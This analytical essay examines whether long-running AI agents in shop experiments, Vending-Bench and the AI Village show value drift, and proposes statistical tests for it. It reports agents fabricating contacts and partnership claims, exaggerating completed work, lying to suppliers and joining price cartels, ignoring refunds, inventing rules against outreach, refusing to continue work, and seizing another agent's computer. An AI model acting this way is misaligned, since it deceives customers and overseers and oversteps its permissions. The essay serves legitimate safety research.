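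The figures on the manager agent, called Seymour Cash, are also hard to interpret. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Whether the shop became stricter overall depends on the counts before Cash arrived, which Anthropic doesn't give. If there had been 100 discounts, 10 refunds and 10 credits, the total would have fallen from 120 to 70, but with 20 discounts, 40 refunds and 20 credits, it would have risen from 80 to 164. Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Cash.

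### Language that escalates

The best candidate for drift in these shops is the way the agents talked to each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Claudius's summary of one such session listed 27 notes about the journey and a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes.

Andon Labs saw something similar across its wider network, which by August 2025 had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, six models and more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes grandiose language that "seemingly grows over time" as agents interact with themselves and each other. In one case, customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs handled by hand, but its team didn't respond for a while. The CEO agent began to reason about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and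 wrote many notes and tasks in the same style. In extreme cases, agents became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

A feedback loop of this kind could produce value drift, since the agent's notes may bring the crisis back after the scaffold has cleared the context. But Andon Labs gives no counts, so it's unclear how much the language grew, or whether later weeks simply contained more conversations between agents. There is also some evidence of stability. The agents under the CEO worked with it for months, and Andon Labs never saw one overrule or sidestep its decisions, or any agent take a power-seeking action to match the talk of empires. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly rambling with firmer prompts, which shows that the behavior was easy to suppress, but a firmer prompt can override a bad note without removing its influence. Researchers could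 test for that influence by giving a fresh copy of the same model the crisis notes, followed by an ordinary refund request, and checking whether it handles the request worse than a copy with neutral notes.

Much of what Andon Labs calls misalignment also came from customers. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered a thousand of these, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 bill out of the $50,000 of credit it had just issued. At a customer's request, the agent also put a trust score and a business score in every message, and it seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of the profit goal often got them to pursue it again. This fits agents losing track of a goal under pressure better than it fits agents permanently abandoning it.

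### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs moved to larger premises in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and two human employees. The three-year lease cost $7,500 a month. Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs' agent-run businesses has a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communication and logistics, so a change in how the store treats people could begin with any of these agents.

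The best-documented change at Andon Market concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

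Luna's later recommendation to dismiss the employee suggests that it had lost track of the attendance policy, although the policy and the months of warnings alone might have suggested that it had become more lenient. But Andon Labs reminded Luna of the policy and, at the same time, asked whether the employee should stay. The question alone may have prompted the recommendation, and by then there was also far more lateness on record. A cleaner test would give the attendance record to several fresh copies of Luna and vary both whether they see the policy and whether they are asked if the employee should stay.

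The agent at the Stockholm café is called Mona and runs on Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on two odd orders from its first weeks, 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. If the shelf later stopped filling up, that would not show a change in values, because Mona might have learned what the kitchen could do, or the baristas might have started catching the orders earlier.

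Sales figures don't settle the matter either. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening in mid-April, with less than $5,000 left of the original budget. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November most days brought fewer than 10 purchases, and the cost of running the model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. The first sales figure is a total in dollars and the second is a daily count of purchases, so together they don't establish a decline. Even if sales did decline, the cause could be that customers' curiosity had worn off. Comparing Luna with Mona doesn't settle the matter either, because the two differ in model, city and line of business.

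### The same business, five times over

Unlike any of these shops, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) can show how much outcomes vary from the same start. It gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent researched products, emailed simulated suppliers, set prices and sent a sub-agent to fill the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The context held the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent could keep further notes in three databases.

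Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula that started from each product's usual daily sales, adjusted them for price, weekday, month, weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. These customers can't learn that Claude can be persuaded by a good story, which removes one of the main confounds of Project Vend. They also don't haggle over discounts, so the benchmark can't be used to study haggling.

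Backlund and Petersson report five runs per model:

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
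| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The variation between runs is the most useful result for interpreting a real shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold 1,560 items on average but none in its worst run, and it increased its net worth in three of five runs. With the same weights, instructions and starting balance, one agent worked out that sales rise at weekends and another tried to close the business after about 18 simulated days. So Project Vend could have been a good or a bad run for its model.

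Failures usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. On the morning of the expected date in the supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, though they might come later that day. The sub-agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. A person would have checked again later, but the agents often turned to irrelevant actions instead. In the 18-day run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted hundreds of times to continue, it refused or wrote nothing useful.

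The agent's refusal to run the shop at the end of that log makes sense given what it believed, that the business no longer existed and that someone was stealing from it. To someone who read only the end, it would look as if the agent no longer wanted to run a shop. To check for a change in values, a tester would correct those beliefs, clear the context and see whether the agent went back to work. Agents did recover, though rarely. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent had given up and spent hundreds of messages complaining of boredom and dread. It resumed sales after it noticed the date on an email and realized that its products had arrived. Claudius also began to recover from its identity crisis after noticing the date.

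Average curves can suggest drift where there is none. Tool use by both o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined over the simulated months. Backlund and Petersson attribute most of this decline to fewer runs still being active as the days went by. But some of it was real, because o3-mini spent long stretches doing little but waiting for the next day.

### Whether a full context explains the failures

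Backlund and Petersson also asked whether agents fail because their context fills up. Across the nine models in the table, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing input can't be the sole explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's mean and worst results are also identical to the cent, which suggests that its row may rest on a single run.

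The higher figure wouldn't show that a full context causes failure either. Both columns count simulated days, and a model that sends more messages per day fills its context and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days. Averages for each model also don't show what happened in individual runs.

Other results support the conclusion better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had filled, and GPT-4o mini's performance also declined with a context of only 10,000 tokens. Context length probably still matters somewhat, since GPT-4o mini did worse with larger contexts than with smaller ones. A full context could also do damage later, because each new message pushes out an old one, and the agent may lose a delivery date or a supplier's address weeks after the context fills.

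### Newer models and Vending-Bench 2

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 led in July 2026 with $11,181.87. That is about 18 percent of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

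A final balance doesn't show whether an agent treated suppliers or customers differently in December than in January. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, comes somewhat closer because it examines how performance changes over time and across operating scales. But an agent's performance can decline while its values stay the same.

Andon Labs' descriptions of how each model behaved are more informative, especially about what happens when an operator upgrades. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking conduct in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and that the company found no instance of the deceptive conduct. Opus 4.8 also earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the conduct returned in the next model, which lied to a supplier about a competing quote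 and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. If one shop had switched to each of these models as it came out, its logs would show an agent that deceived its suppliers, stopped at the end of May and started again in June, even if no individual model had drifted.

Refunds would be a good place to look for drift within a run. In the Arena version, several agents compete at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six of these contests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came out ahead. During one contest, Opus 5 reasoned that it could leave refund emails unanswered because nothing clearly penalized this. Dividing the refunds in the logs by the number of justified demands each month should show whether it ignored them from the first week or came to do so over the year.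 The last month needs separate treatment, because an agent that knows the simulation is about to end has less reason to keep its customers happy.

### What the shop records could still show

Project Vend's records probably contain enough for a much better analysis than a chart of profits. Andon Labs already exports its agents' inputs and outputs for review, and the founders have said that they monitor every interaction in the San Francisco store. The analyst would begin with a list of every request for a concession, including the refused ones. For each request, the list would give:

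- the date, the site and a code for the customer
- the type of request, such as a discount code, a cut in a quoted price, a free item, a refund or store credit
- the reason the customer gave and how hard the customer pressed, as scored by raters who don't know the date or the outcome
- how often the customer had asked before, and with what success
- the share of the price the agent gave up, both in its first answer and after any ruling by the manager agent
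- the versions of the model, prompt and tools in use at the time

All types of concession should be recorded together because Cash replaced some discounts with refunds. Unprompted offers need a separate list, with their rate calculated per conversation.

Sorting by type and customer also prevents a false trend that appears when the mix of requests changes. Suppose that the agent always grants 20 percent of polite requests and 60 percent of insistent ones, and that its customers gradually tire of insisting:

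| | Polite requests granted | Insistent requests granted | All requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early weeks | 8 of 40 | 36 of 60 | 44% |
| Late weeks | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28% |

The overall rate drops by 16 points, although the agent treats each kind of request exactly as before.

The analyst would then split the timeline at every change of model, prompt, tool or manager, and estimate

log(p / (1 − p)) = type + customer + period + d × days since the period began

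Here *p* is the probability that the agent grants a request. Each period has its own starting level, which absorbs the jump from an upgrade. Two changes on the same day count as one jump because their effects can't be separated. The remaining trend, *d*, could indicate drift. A model swap that leaves the notes in place is particularly useful. If the notes had been making the agent more generous, some of that effect might carry over to the new model, whereas a trend caused by an overfull context should vanish when the context is cleared.

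Customers would still gain experience as the agent aged, making the two effects hard to separate. The openings in New York and London help because they brought in new customers when the business already had months of notes. If the sites shared those notes, the analyst could compare newcomers who arrived early with those who arrived late, who would be about as inexperienced but would deal with an older agent. Newcomers may have read on Slack about earlier tricks, so the analyst should also look for copied arguments.

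Every day, Andon Labs' agents receive the same scheduled message prompting them to reflect on their goals and actions, so their answers can be compared as their notes accumulate. Raters could score how much weight each answer gives to profit and how much to pleasing customers. An agent may not act on what it writes, but an analyst could use a steady shift in these answers to decide which weeks to examine first. The analyst could also count grandiose phrases per thousand words, keeping conversations between agents separate from those with customers.

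The number of requests may be the main limit. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of requests granted, with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, an analyst needs about 290 independent requests in each period. Requests to one agent are not independent, so the analyst would need more than that. Anthropic's staff may have made enough requests. In the Stockholm café, even if ten customers a day all asked for a discount, each period would have to last about a month with no change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

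## The AI Village, 2025–2026

The AI Village has run longer than Project Vend and involves more agents. Since 2 April 2025, AI Digest, a nonprofit that tracks what AI systems can do, has put agents built on models from competing companies into one group chat and given them goals such as raising money for charity. One agent has kept a continuous memory for almost nineteen months. AI Digest has reported that many agents drifted from their goals, and it lets researchers examine most of the logs. But it has run almost every model as a single copy, so researchers can seldom compare an agent that changed with another copy of the same model.

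### A computer, a chat and a memory

Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in the group chat. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes an ordinary agent loop in which each prompt includes a screenshot and each action is something such as a click or a chat message. In 2025 the operators set a new goal every one to four weeks, and by mid-2026 they usually set one every Monday. They also send up to four steering messages a week.

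After every 40 actions or so, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, adds this note to the agent's memory, and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent rewrites it to be shorter. The agent keeps its memory when the goal changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 358,414 computer actions by 22 November 2026, according to AI Digest's page on the agent. At one note per 40 actions, that is about 9,000 rounds of note-taking, while a resident of Smallville reflected perhaps four to six times. If distortions can build up in an agent's notes, there were many chances for that to happen here.

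Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that agents tend to keep their conclusions through this process but lose the doubts attached to them. In one case, agents offered the charity Heifer International a website that checks eligibility for benefits. Heifer sent back a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the site was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

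Forgetting can also have a lasting effect. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. A chart of its tweets would show a lasting change in behavior, but a one-line reminder might reverse it.

### What changed around the agents

The Village's setup has never stayed the same for long. The table draws on AI Digest's timeline, the Village's review of 2025 and the operators' later posts.

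| Date | Agents | Hours per weekday | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | 4 | 2 | Viewers can write in the group chat |
| 15–24 April 2025 | 4 | 2 | GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro replace GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 22–23 May 2025 | 4 | 2 | GPT-4.1 leaves; Claude Opus 4 joins |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 | 3 | Operators close the chat to viewers at some point this summer |
| 18 August 2025 | 7 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join |
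| September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Claude Opus 4 leaves; Claude Sonnet 4.5 joins |
| October 2025 | 7 | 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 joins; Grok 4 leaves |
| By February 2026 | 11 | 4 | Operators have removed o3 and told agents not to send people unsolicited messages |
| June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | The chat usually has two rooms, one for the leading models; agents need approval to contact people |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | A side Village with 11 more agents is open to humans |

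The Village grew from 8 agent-hours a day (four agents running for two hours) to 216 (27 agents running for eight hours). If every agent fabricated something once per 100 hours throughout, the Village would go from about one fabrication every two and a half weeks to more than two a day.

The changes in guidance also affected what agents did. During two goals in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens reached a real address. The operators then told agents not to contact people uninvited, and later added a tool for requesting permission. A count of emails to strangers would show the agents becoming more reserved, but the change in the prompt could account for all of it.

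In the summer of 2026, the operators wrote in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* that agents running on GPT-5.6 had started limiting their own outreach more strictly than the prompt required. One of them, Luna, had filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AI agents. This is closer to value drift, because an agent that keeps rereading its own rules could become more and more reluctant to send messages. But several GPT-5.6 agents did the same thing, so the model may tend to read the operators' rule too broadly. If so, a new GPT-5.6 agent would write similar rules in its first week.

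### Spreadsheets and a list of 93 people

The same post, from late August 2026, says that many agents have shown goal drift and that some hardly respond to the Village's stated goal. The review of 2025 had already concluded that agents developed habits that overrode explicit instructions. OpenAI's agents left assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure, Google's agents assumed that working systems were broken, and Anthropic's agents exaggerated their achievements. For example, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

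The operators don't give early and late rates for any of these habits, and some seem to have been there from the start, before the models had much time to drift. In *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025), Tekofsky described Opus 4 as its own biggest fan and found similar patterns in Opus 4.1, which had joined less than three weeks earlier. GPT-5 joined the same day as Opus 4.1 and began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet.

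In early September 2025, Tekofsky thought GPT-5 seemed free of o3's problems, though it was too soon to be sure. By February 2026, the operators called both GPT-5 and o3 notorious for neglecting their goals for weeks in favor of spreadsheets. GPT-5 might have drifted in between, or picked up the habit from o3, with which it shared a chat for months. It might also have had the habit from the start, since neglect that lasts for weeks takes weeks to observe.

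The contact list dates from a goal in May and June 2025, when the agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. The other agents went along with this, and all of them lost more than eight hours to it. The operators attribute the error to o3's habit of filling gaps with plausible placeholder data and then forgetting that the data was fake. This explanation doesn't require any change in what o3 was disposed to choose.

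o3's work on spreadsheets fits the idea of drift somewhat better, because it continued for weeks and across several goals. Tekofsky describes o3 working through 856 rows of a master spreadsheet while ignoring prompts to work on the assigned goal. It may have kept returning to the spreadsheet because of its notes, or it may be more inclined to work on spreadsheets than most models. Running several fresh copies of o3 with the same goal would help distinguish these explanations.

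### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile adversary

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the Village's best-documented case. In the summer of 2025 it spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online shop because it kept misclicking. It concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help. The staff eventually gave it a pep talk and helped with its computer. Tekofsky dates the breakdown to when the operators closed the chat to viewers, which suggests that losing human help played a part. But the operators give inconsistent dates for the closure. In their review, they place it midway through the shop competition, which began in late June, while Binksmith describes viewers writing in the chat until August. According to the timeline, Gemini was already desperately seeking technical support during the free week before the competition.

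The problem returned in a stranger form a year later, when Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed to prove an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that on 22 June, after Gemini had believed this for weeks, the operators asked the other agents to help. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, some agents told Gemini the threat was imaginary, others begged it not to dismantle its firewall, and one took over its computer without asking. After nine minutes, Gemini concluded that everything worked.

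The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and still there a week later. After the correction, Gemini also accepted the Village's goals again instead of battling its adversary. This looks like what one would expect if a false belief had been driving its behavior. If Gemini had come to care less about assigned goals, a working computer should not have made much difference. However, a dozen or so agents were also urging Gemini to behave differently, so the correction may not be the only cause of the change.

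However, Gemini went on to blame bugs for most of its difficulties. According to a summary that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for Gemini's page in November 2026, the retraction didn't hold for long, though some of the browser and typing problems were real. Gemini twice concluded from failed clicks that it was being persecuted, and both times it abandoned the idea when others intervened. A lasting disposition to blame its tools would explain this pattern at least as well as drift would.

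### "In this simulation"

The operators also report a change in how agents see themselves. In early 2025, agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend their events in person. By the end of the year, they more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. The review's example is Gemini 3 Pro, which reasoned that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

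Gemini 3 Pro was not in the Village that spring, so the example can't show an agent changing its mind. A newer model may have arrived with that assumption. To find out whether any agent acquired it during the run, an analyst would have to count such remarks per thousand pieces of reasoning in agents that were there throughout, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents might also have started writing the date and the word "simulation" only after the prompt changed.

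### 64 cases in 109,000 summaries

The only systematic count in the review of 2025 concerns deception. The operators searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning for cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. They found 64, or about one per 1,700 summaries. For example, agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

This count covers a narrow kind of deception. It excludes agents that invent data without saying so in their reasoning, and agents like o3 that forget what they have invented. The denominator also includes many summaries about clicking on things, where the agent had no occasion to lie. A better rate would divide by the number of times an agent had to report a result it didn't have.

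For drift, the main problem is that the review doesn't break down the cases or the summaries by date, so readers can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. Even if the rate did rise, the cause could be one new model rather than drift.

### One instance of each model, with one memory

The main obstacle, which the operators acknowledge, is that each model has one persistent instance in the Village, so its behavior could reflect either the model or the memory that instance has accumulated. In their example, Gemini logged repeated interface errors while running its shop, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. The operators ask whether a fresh instance of Gemini would develop the same pattern.

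There is a third possibility, which is that the other agents were responsible. Tekofsky points out that the agents mostly prompt each other and tend to agree with whatever they hear. These explanations look alike in the logs, but they predict different results in repeated runs:

| Source of the belief that the computer is broken | Fresh copies running alone | Fresh copies in the Village chat |
|---|---|---|
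| The model's own habits | Most develop it | Most develop it |
| An accident in one agent's notes | Few develop it | Few develop it |
| The influence of other agents | Few develop it | Most develop it |

The causes probably reinforce each other. Tekofsky describes a "continuous drift" in which 37 logged errors lead the agent to expect another. If a human then explains that the agent clicked in the wrong place, that explanation is one line in its memory against 38 entries supporting the other view. Gemini's complaints also made other agents doubt their own computers, and Gemini could then record their agreement in its notes as further proof.

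The operators have run a few experiments that remove some of the agents' influence on one another. In August 2025 the agents had a week to complete as many online games as they could. They announced which games they were beating, and those who copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. When the operators repeated the goal without sharing over the group chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. So an agent's attachment to a game depends partly on what it hears from others, and someone who saw only the repeat might have mistaken it for a firm preference.

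In other runs, a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals. The operators found these agents typically about as effective as the whole Village. That comparison doesn't show what the agents were disposed to do, so the logs of those runs would be more useful for studying value drift. If a solo agent with no earlier notes also abandoned its goal for a spreadsheet, neither other agents nor a long history could be the cause.

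For four months the operators also ran a near-duplicate, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, and didn't notice a major difference in competence. But a chart on Gemini's page suggests that the two copies behaved differently toward other agents. It scores how often per hour each agent directs others (positive) or is directed by them (negative). The first Opus 4.5 scored +0.3 and the second −0.2, while the 16 agents on the chart ranged from +1.0 to −0.7. The same weights evidently don't guarantee the same social role, but the copies differed in both scaffold and memory, so it's unclear which caused the gap. The side Village might provide better pairs if it runs some of the same models in the same scaffold.

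### A better Village with no better agents

The operators found that agents of late 2025 did much better than those of early 2025, staying on task longer and generally being more truthful. The operators treat this as evidence that newer models are more capable, and it is good evidence of that. It isn't evidence that any individual agent improved, because most of the agents were new. Three of the four original agents had gone by 24 April 2025.

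The difference between models is large enough to produce the trend by itself. When the agents had to build a digital museum, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 8 exhibits and Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18. If a Village had four agents that made 8 exhibits each, and the operators replaced two of them with agents that made 18 each, the average would rise from 8 to 13 without any change in the two remaining agents.

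The average could even hide a decline. If the two remaining agents slip from 8 exhibits to 6, the Village's average still rises to 12. For a Village of constant size *N*, the change in the average output *y* is

ΔA = (1/N) × [Σ(y_late − y_early) over agents that stayed + Σ y_late over agents that joined − Σ y_early over agents that left]

In the example this is (−4 + 36 − 16) / 4 = 4. Only the first sum could contain drift, and here it is negative.

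The departures were also selective. The operators removed o3 because it kept spreading false information, and they have retired other agents that disrupted the Village or couldn't use its tools. Removing the agents that fabricate most will lower the Village's rate of fabrication, just as closing the strictest snack shops made the rest look more generous. Chat room assignments similarly affect which agents influence each other. The operators usually separate the leading models from the others, so a model that gets overtaken can be grouped with different agents, and its behavior may change as a result.

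### What an existence proof can establish

The operators claim less than readers might infer from their anecdotes. They call the Village's events existence proofs, meaning concrete examples of what current agents can do with a lot of autonomy. Binksmith told Shaastra that the project was like creating an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. The review warns readers to generalize carefully, since another run might turn out entirely differently.

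One email campaign in the Village was enough to show that agents from leading companies can send strangers false claims about a charity without a human telling them to. The 64 cases show that such agents can also state an intention to fabricate and then follow through. For safety purposes, this may be all an operator needs to know before adding a safeguard, and the Village's operators did add one after the emails.

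A single case can't show how often copies of a model would behave the same way. If only one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro is observed and it decides that it is trapped, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the share of copies that would do so runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. If ten out of ten did, the interval would run from 69 to 100 percent. Even the wider interval overstates what the single case shows, because people write about Gemini because it did something remarkable.

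The Village also can't establish why agents behaved as they did, which affects claims of drift more than most. One log is enough to show that o3 mentioned a contact list that didn't exist. Detecting value drift requires a comparison with a fresh copy of the agent, which one log doesn't contain. The Village has proved that agents can neglect their goals for weeks, but not yet that drift led any of them to do so.

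The Village also shows that an agent can run for months, with changing goals and chaotic fellow agents, without obviously straying from its work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained the operators' reliable baseline for that long, and Tekofsky describes it as always on task.

### Who has examined the logs

Researchers can request access to the *AI Village dataset*, which AI Digest updates about once a week. It contains roughly 165,000 memory entries, 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million computer turns, most of them with screenshots. A changelog lists dated changes to prompts, tools, memory and the list of agents, and AI Digest urges researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behavior over time. The dataset omits the exact prompts, though AI Digest may release them separately to vetted researchers. Without them, researchers can see what an agent remembered and did but can't replay a decision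 exactly.

Several people have begun to use the records. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a guest post that treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a natural case study of compounding misalignment, an article on how Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 persuade others, and grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for further work. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, offers a stream in which participants can analyze the data or run their own version of the Village. None of the listed titles mentions a comparison with fresh copies. In June 2026, Binksmith was still suggesting that outsiders study how cooperativeness varies over time.

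The operators report that a deeper analysis found despair had pushed Gemini into misalignment. That is hard to establish from one Gemini, because constant failures in the interface could have caused both the despair and the misconduct. If so, relieving the despair would have done little to prevent the misconduct.

### Following one agent through similar weeks

An analyst could start with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has been in the Village since 24 April 2025. The agents' goals keep changing, but some recur. Between May and October 2025 the operators gave the agents six periods of free time, and they have given them more since. Gemini, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were present for all six. Free time shows fairly directly what an agent is disposed to choose, and each record of a computer session includes the session's goal. The analyst could sort the sessions into types, such as art, spreadsheets and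 repairs, and check whether each agent's mix shifts steadily or fluctuates without a trend. Fundraising also recurs. The agents raised $1,984 in spring 2025 and later ran a campaign for Doctors Without Borders.

A second measure would be the share of mistakes that Gemini blames on the system, out of all those that the screenshots show to be its own. A share is better than a count because Gemini makes more mistakes on longer days and in goals that require a lot of clicking. The operators also gave Gemini agents extra instructions on how to click, so the analyst should split the series at that change.

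Claude 3.7 Sonnet could serve as a comparison for 2025. Suppose that, over the same goals, Gemini's share of wrongly blamed mistakes rises from 30 to 60 percent and Claude's from 10 to 20 percent. Whatever affected both agents equally would account for about 10 points of Gemini's rise, leaving 20 points specific to Gemini. Those 20 points could still come from its notes, its model's reaction to the changes or its particular tasks. But the analyst would at least have a trend to explain, and nobody has published one so far.

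### Agents that come back

The operators mention that retired agents can return with their memory intact. An agent's notes stay the same while it is away, but the rest of the Village changes, so its return provides a useful, unplanned comparison. If the agent behaves differently in its first week back than in its last week before retirement, the new peers, prompts or goals must be responsible, because it learned nothing in between.

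The operators could then start several fresh copies of the same model in the same scaffold and give them the returning agent's goal. If the old agent goes back to its spreadsheets and the fresh copies get on with the work, its old notes are the likely cause. One fresh copy wouldn't be enough, since it could be unusual itself. The copies should also work in separate rooms, or they will imitate the returning agent within hours. This is only possible for models that their makers still offer, and some agents have left the Village because a company shut their model down. (Exchanging memories between copies would be a more powerful test, but it requires new runs designed for the purpose.)

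### Scoring without knowing the date

The operators' posts are a poor source for trends because what interests the operators has changed. Agents still interfere with each other's code in every goal, but according to the August 2026 post, the team gives this less prominence because it has become so familiar. A count of such incidents in the posts would fall even if they happened just as often. The automatic summaries have a similar problem because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those on the 2025 timeline, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the newer ones on the agents' pages.

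Human raters would therefore have to score old and new logs together, in random order and without dates. They should also see the screenshots, because even basic facts can be hard to establish. In August 2025 the agents insisted that a file existed, but the staff couldn't find it and thought the agents were hallucinating. Tekofsky reports that the file was real and that o3 had failed to name it. Kozobarich calls what seems to be the same incident a hallucination. A rater who saw only the chat could count it as a hallucination or as a true claim.

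Hiding a log's date from raters won't fully conceal when it was written, because agents write in recognizable ways. AI Digest found that Claude agents had used "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. A rater who recognizes o3 knows that the log is from 2025 or soon after. Comparing early and late logs from the same agent reduces this problem. The raters could also guess the date of each excerpt after scoring it. If they guess well, their scores may partly reflect what they expected to find.

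## Emergence World, 2026: the fifteen-day towns and what was reported

The AI Village's operators kept changing its models, goals and tools, which makes its history hard to interpret. Emergence AI, a New York startup that builds autonomous agents for companies, avoided much of this problem in Emergence World. In spring 2026 it ran five simulated towns for fifteen days, each with ten agents. The towns had the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and differed only in their models. Four towns ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four, with three agents on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The researchers chose these models over flagships to keep costs down. They reported that agents' conduct drifted under the influence of their neighbors, but they never compared an agent that had spent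 days in a town with a fresh copy.

### Energy, credits and votes

Agents lose energy constantly, and an agent dies when its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it must be at home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. At regular intervals, the agents present their recent achievements at Victory Arch, and their peers vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits, or steal up to ten at a time from someone nearby.

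Agents' three other needs are knowledge, self-care and influence. They restore influence by getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, posting on the town billboard or asserting social dominance through physical contact, including punching and intimidation.

A proposal at the Town Hall passes if 70 percent of all agents support it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so in a full town six others have to agree. Proposals can amend the constitution, create tools, and add or remove agents. A language-model agent that doesn't live in the town carries out whatever passes.

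*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) describes the towns as closed environments, but they received New York's live weather and news, and agents could search the internet. All five towns had the same weather and news schedules, so outside events are unlikely to explain large differences between them. Those events could, however, contribute to a difference between the first week and the second.

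### Memories and soul entries

Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, describes three memory systems: a record of dated events, a diary and a list of relationships. At the start of every turn, the scaffold builds a new prompt that includes stored memories, summaries of older events and conversations, the agent's relationships with the level of trust in each, and its current needs.

The prompt also contains what the researchers call the agent's soul, a list of beliefs the agent has written about itself. A heading introduces these as "core identity truths that override all other context". Agents can remove entries and are supposed to add new ones very rarely.

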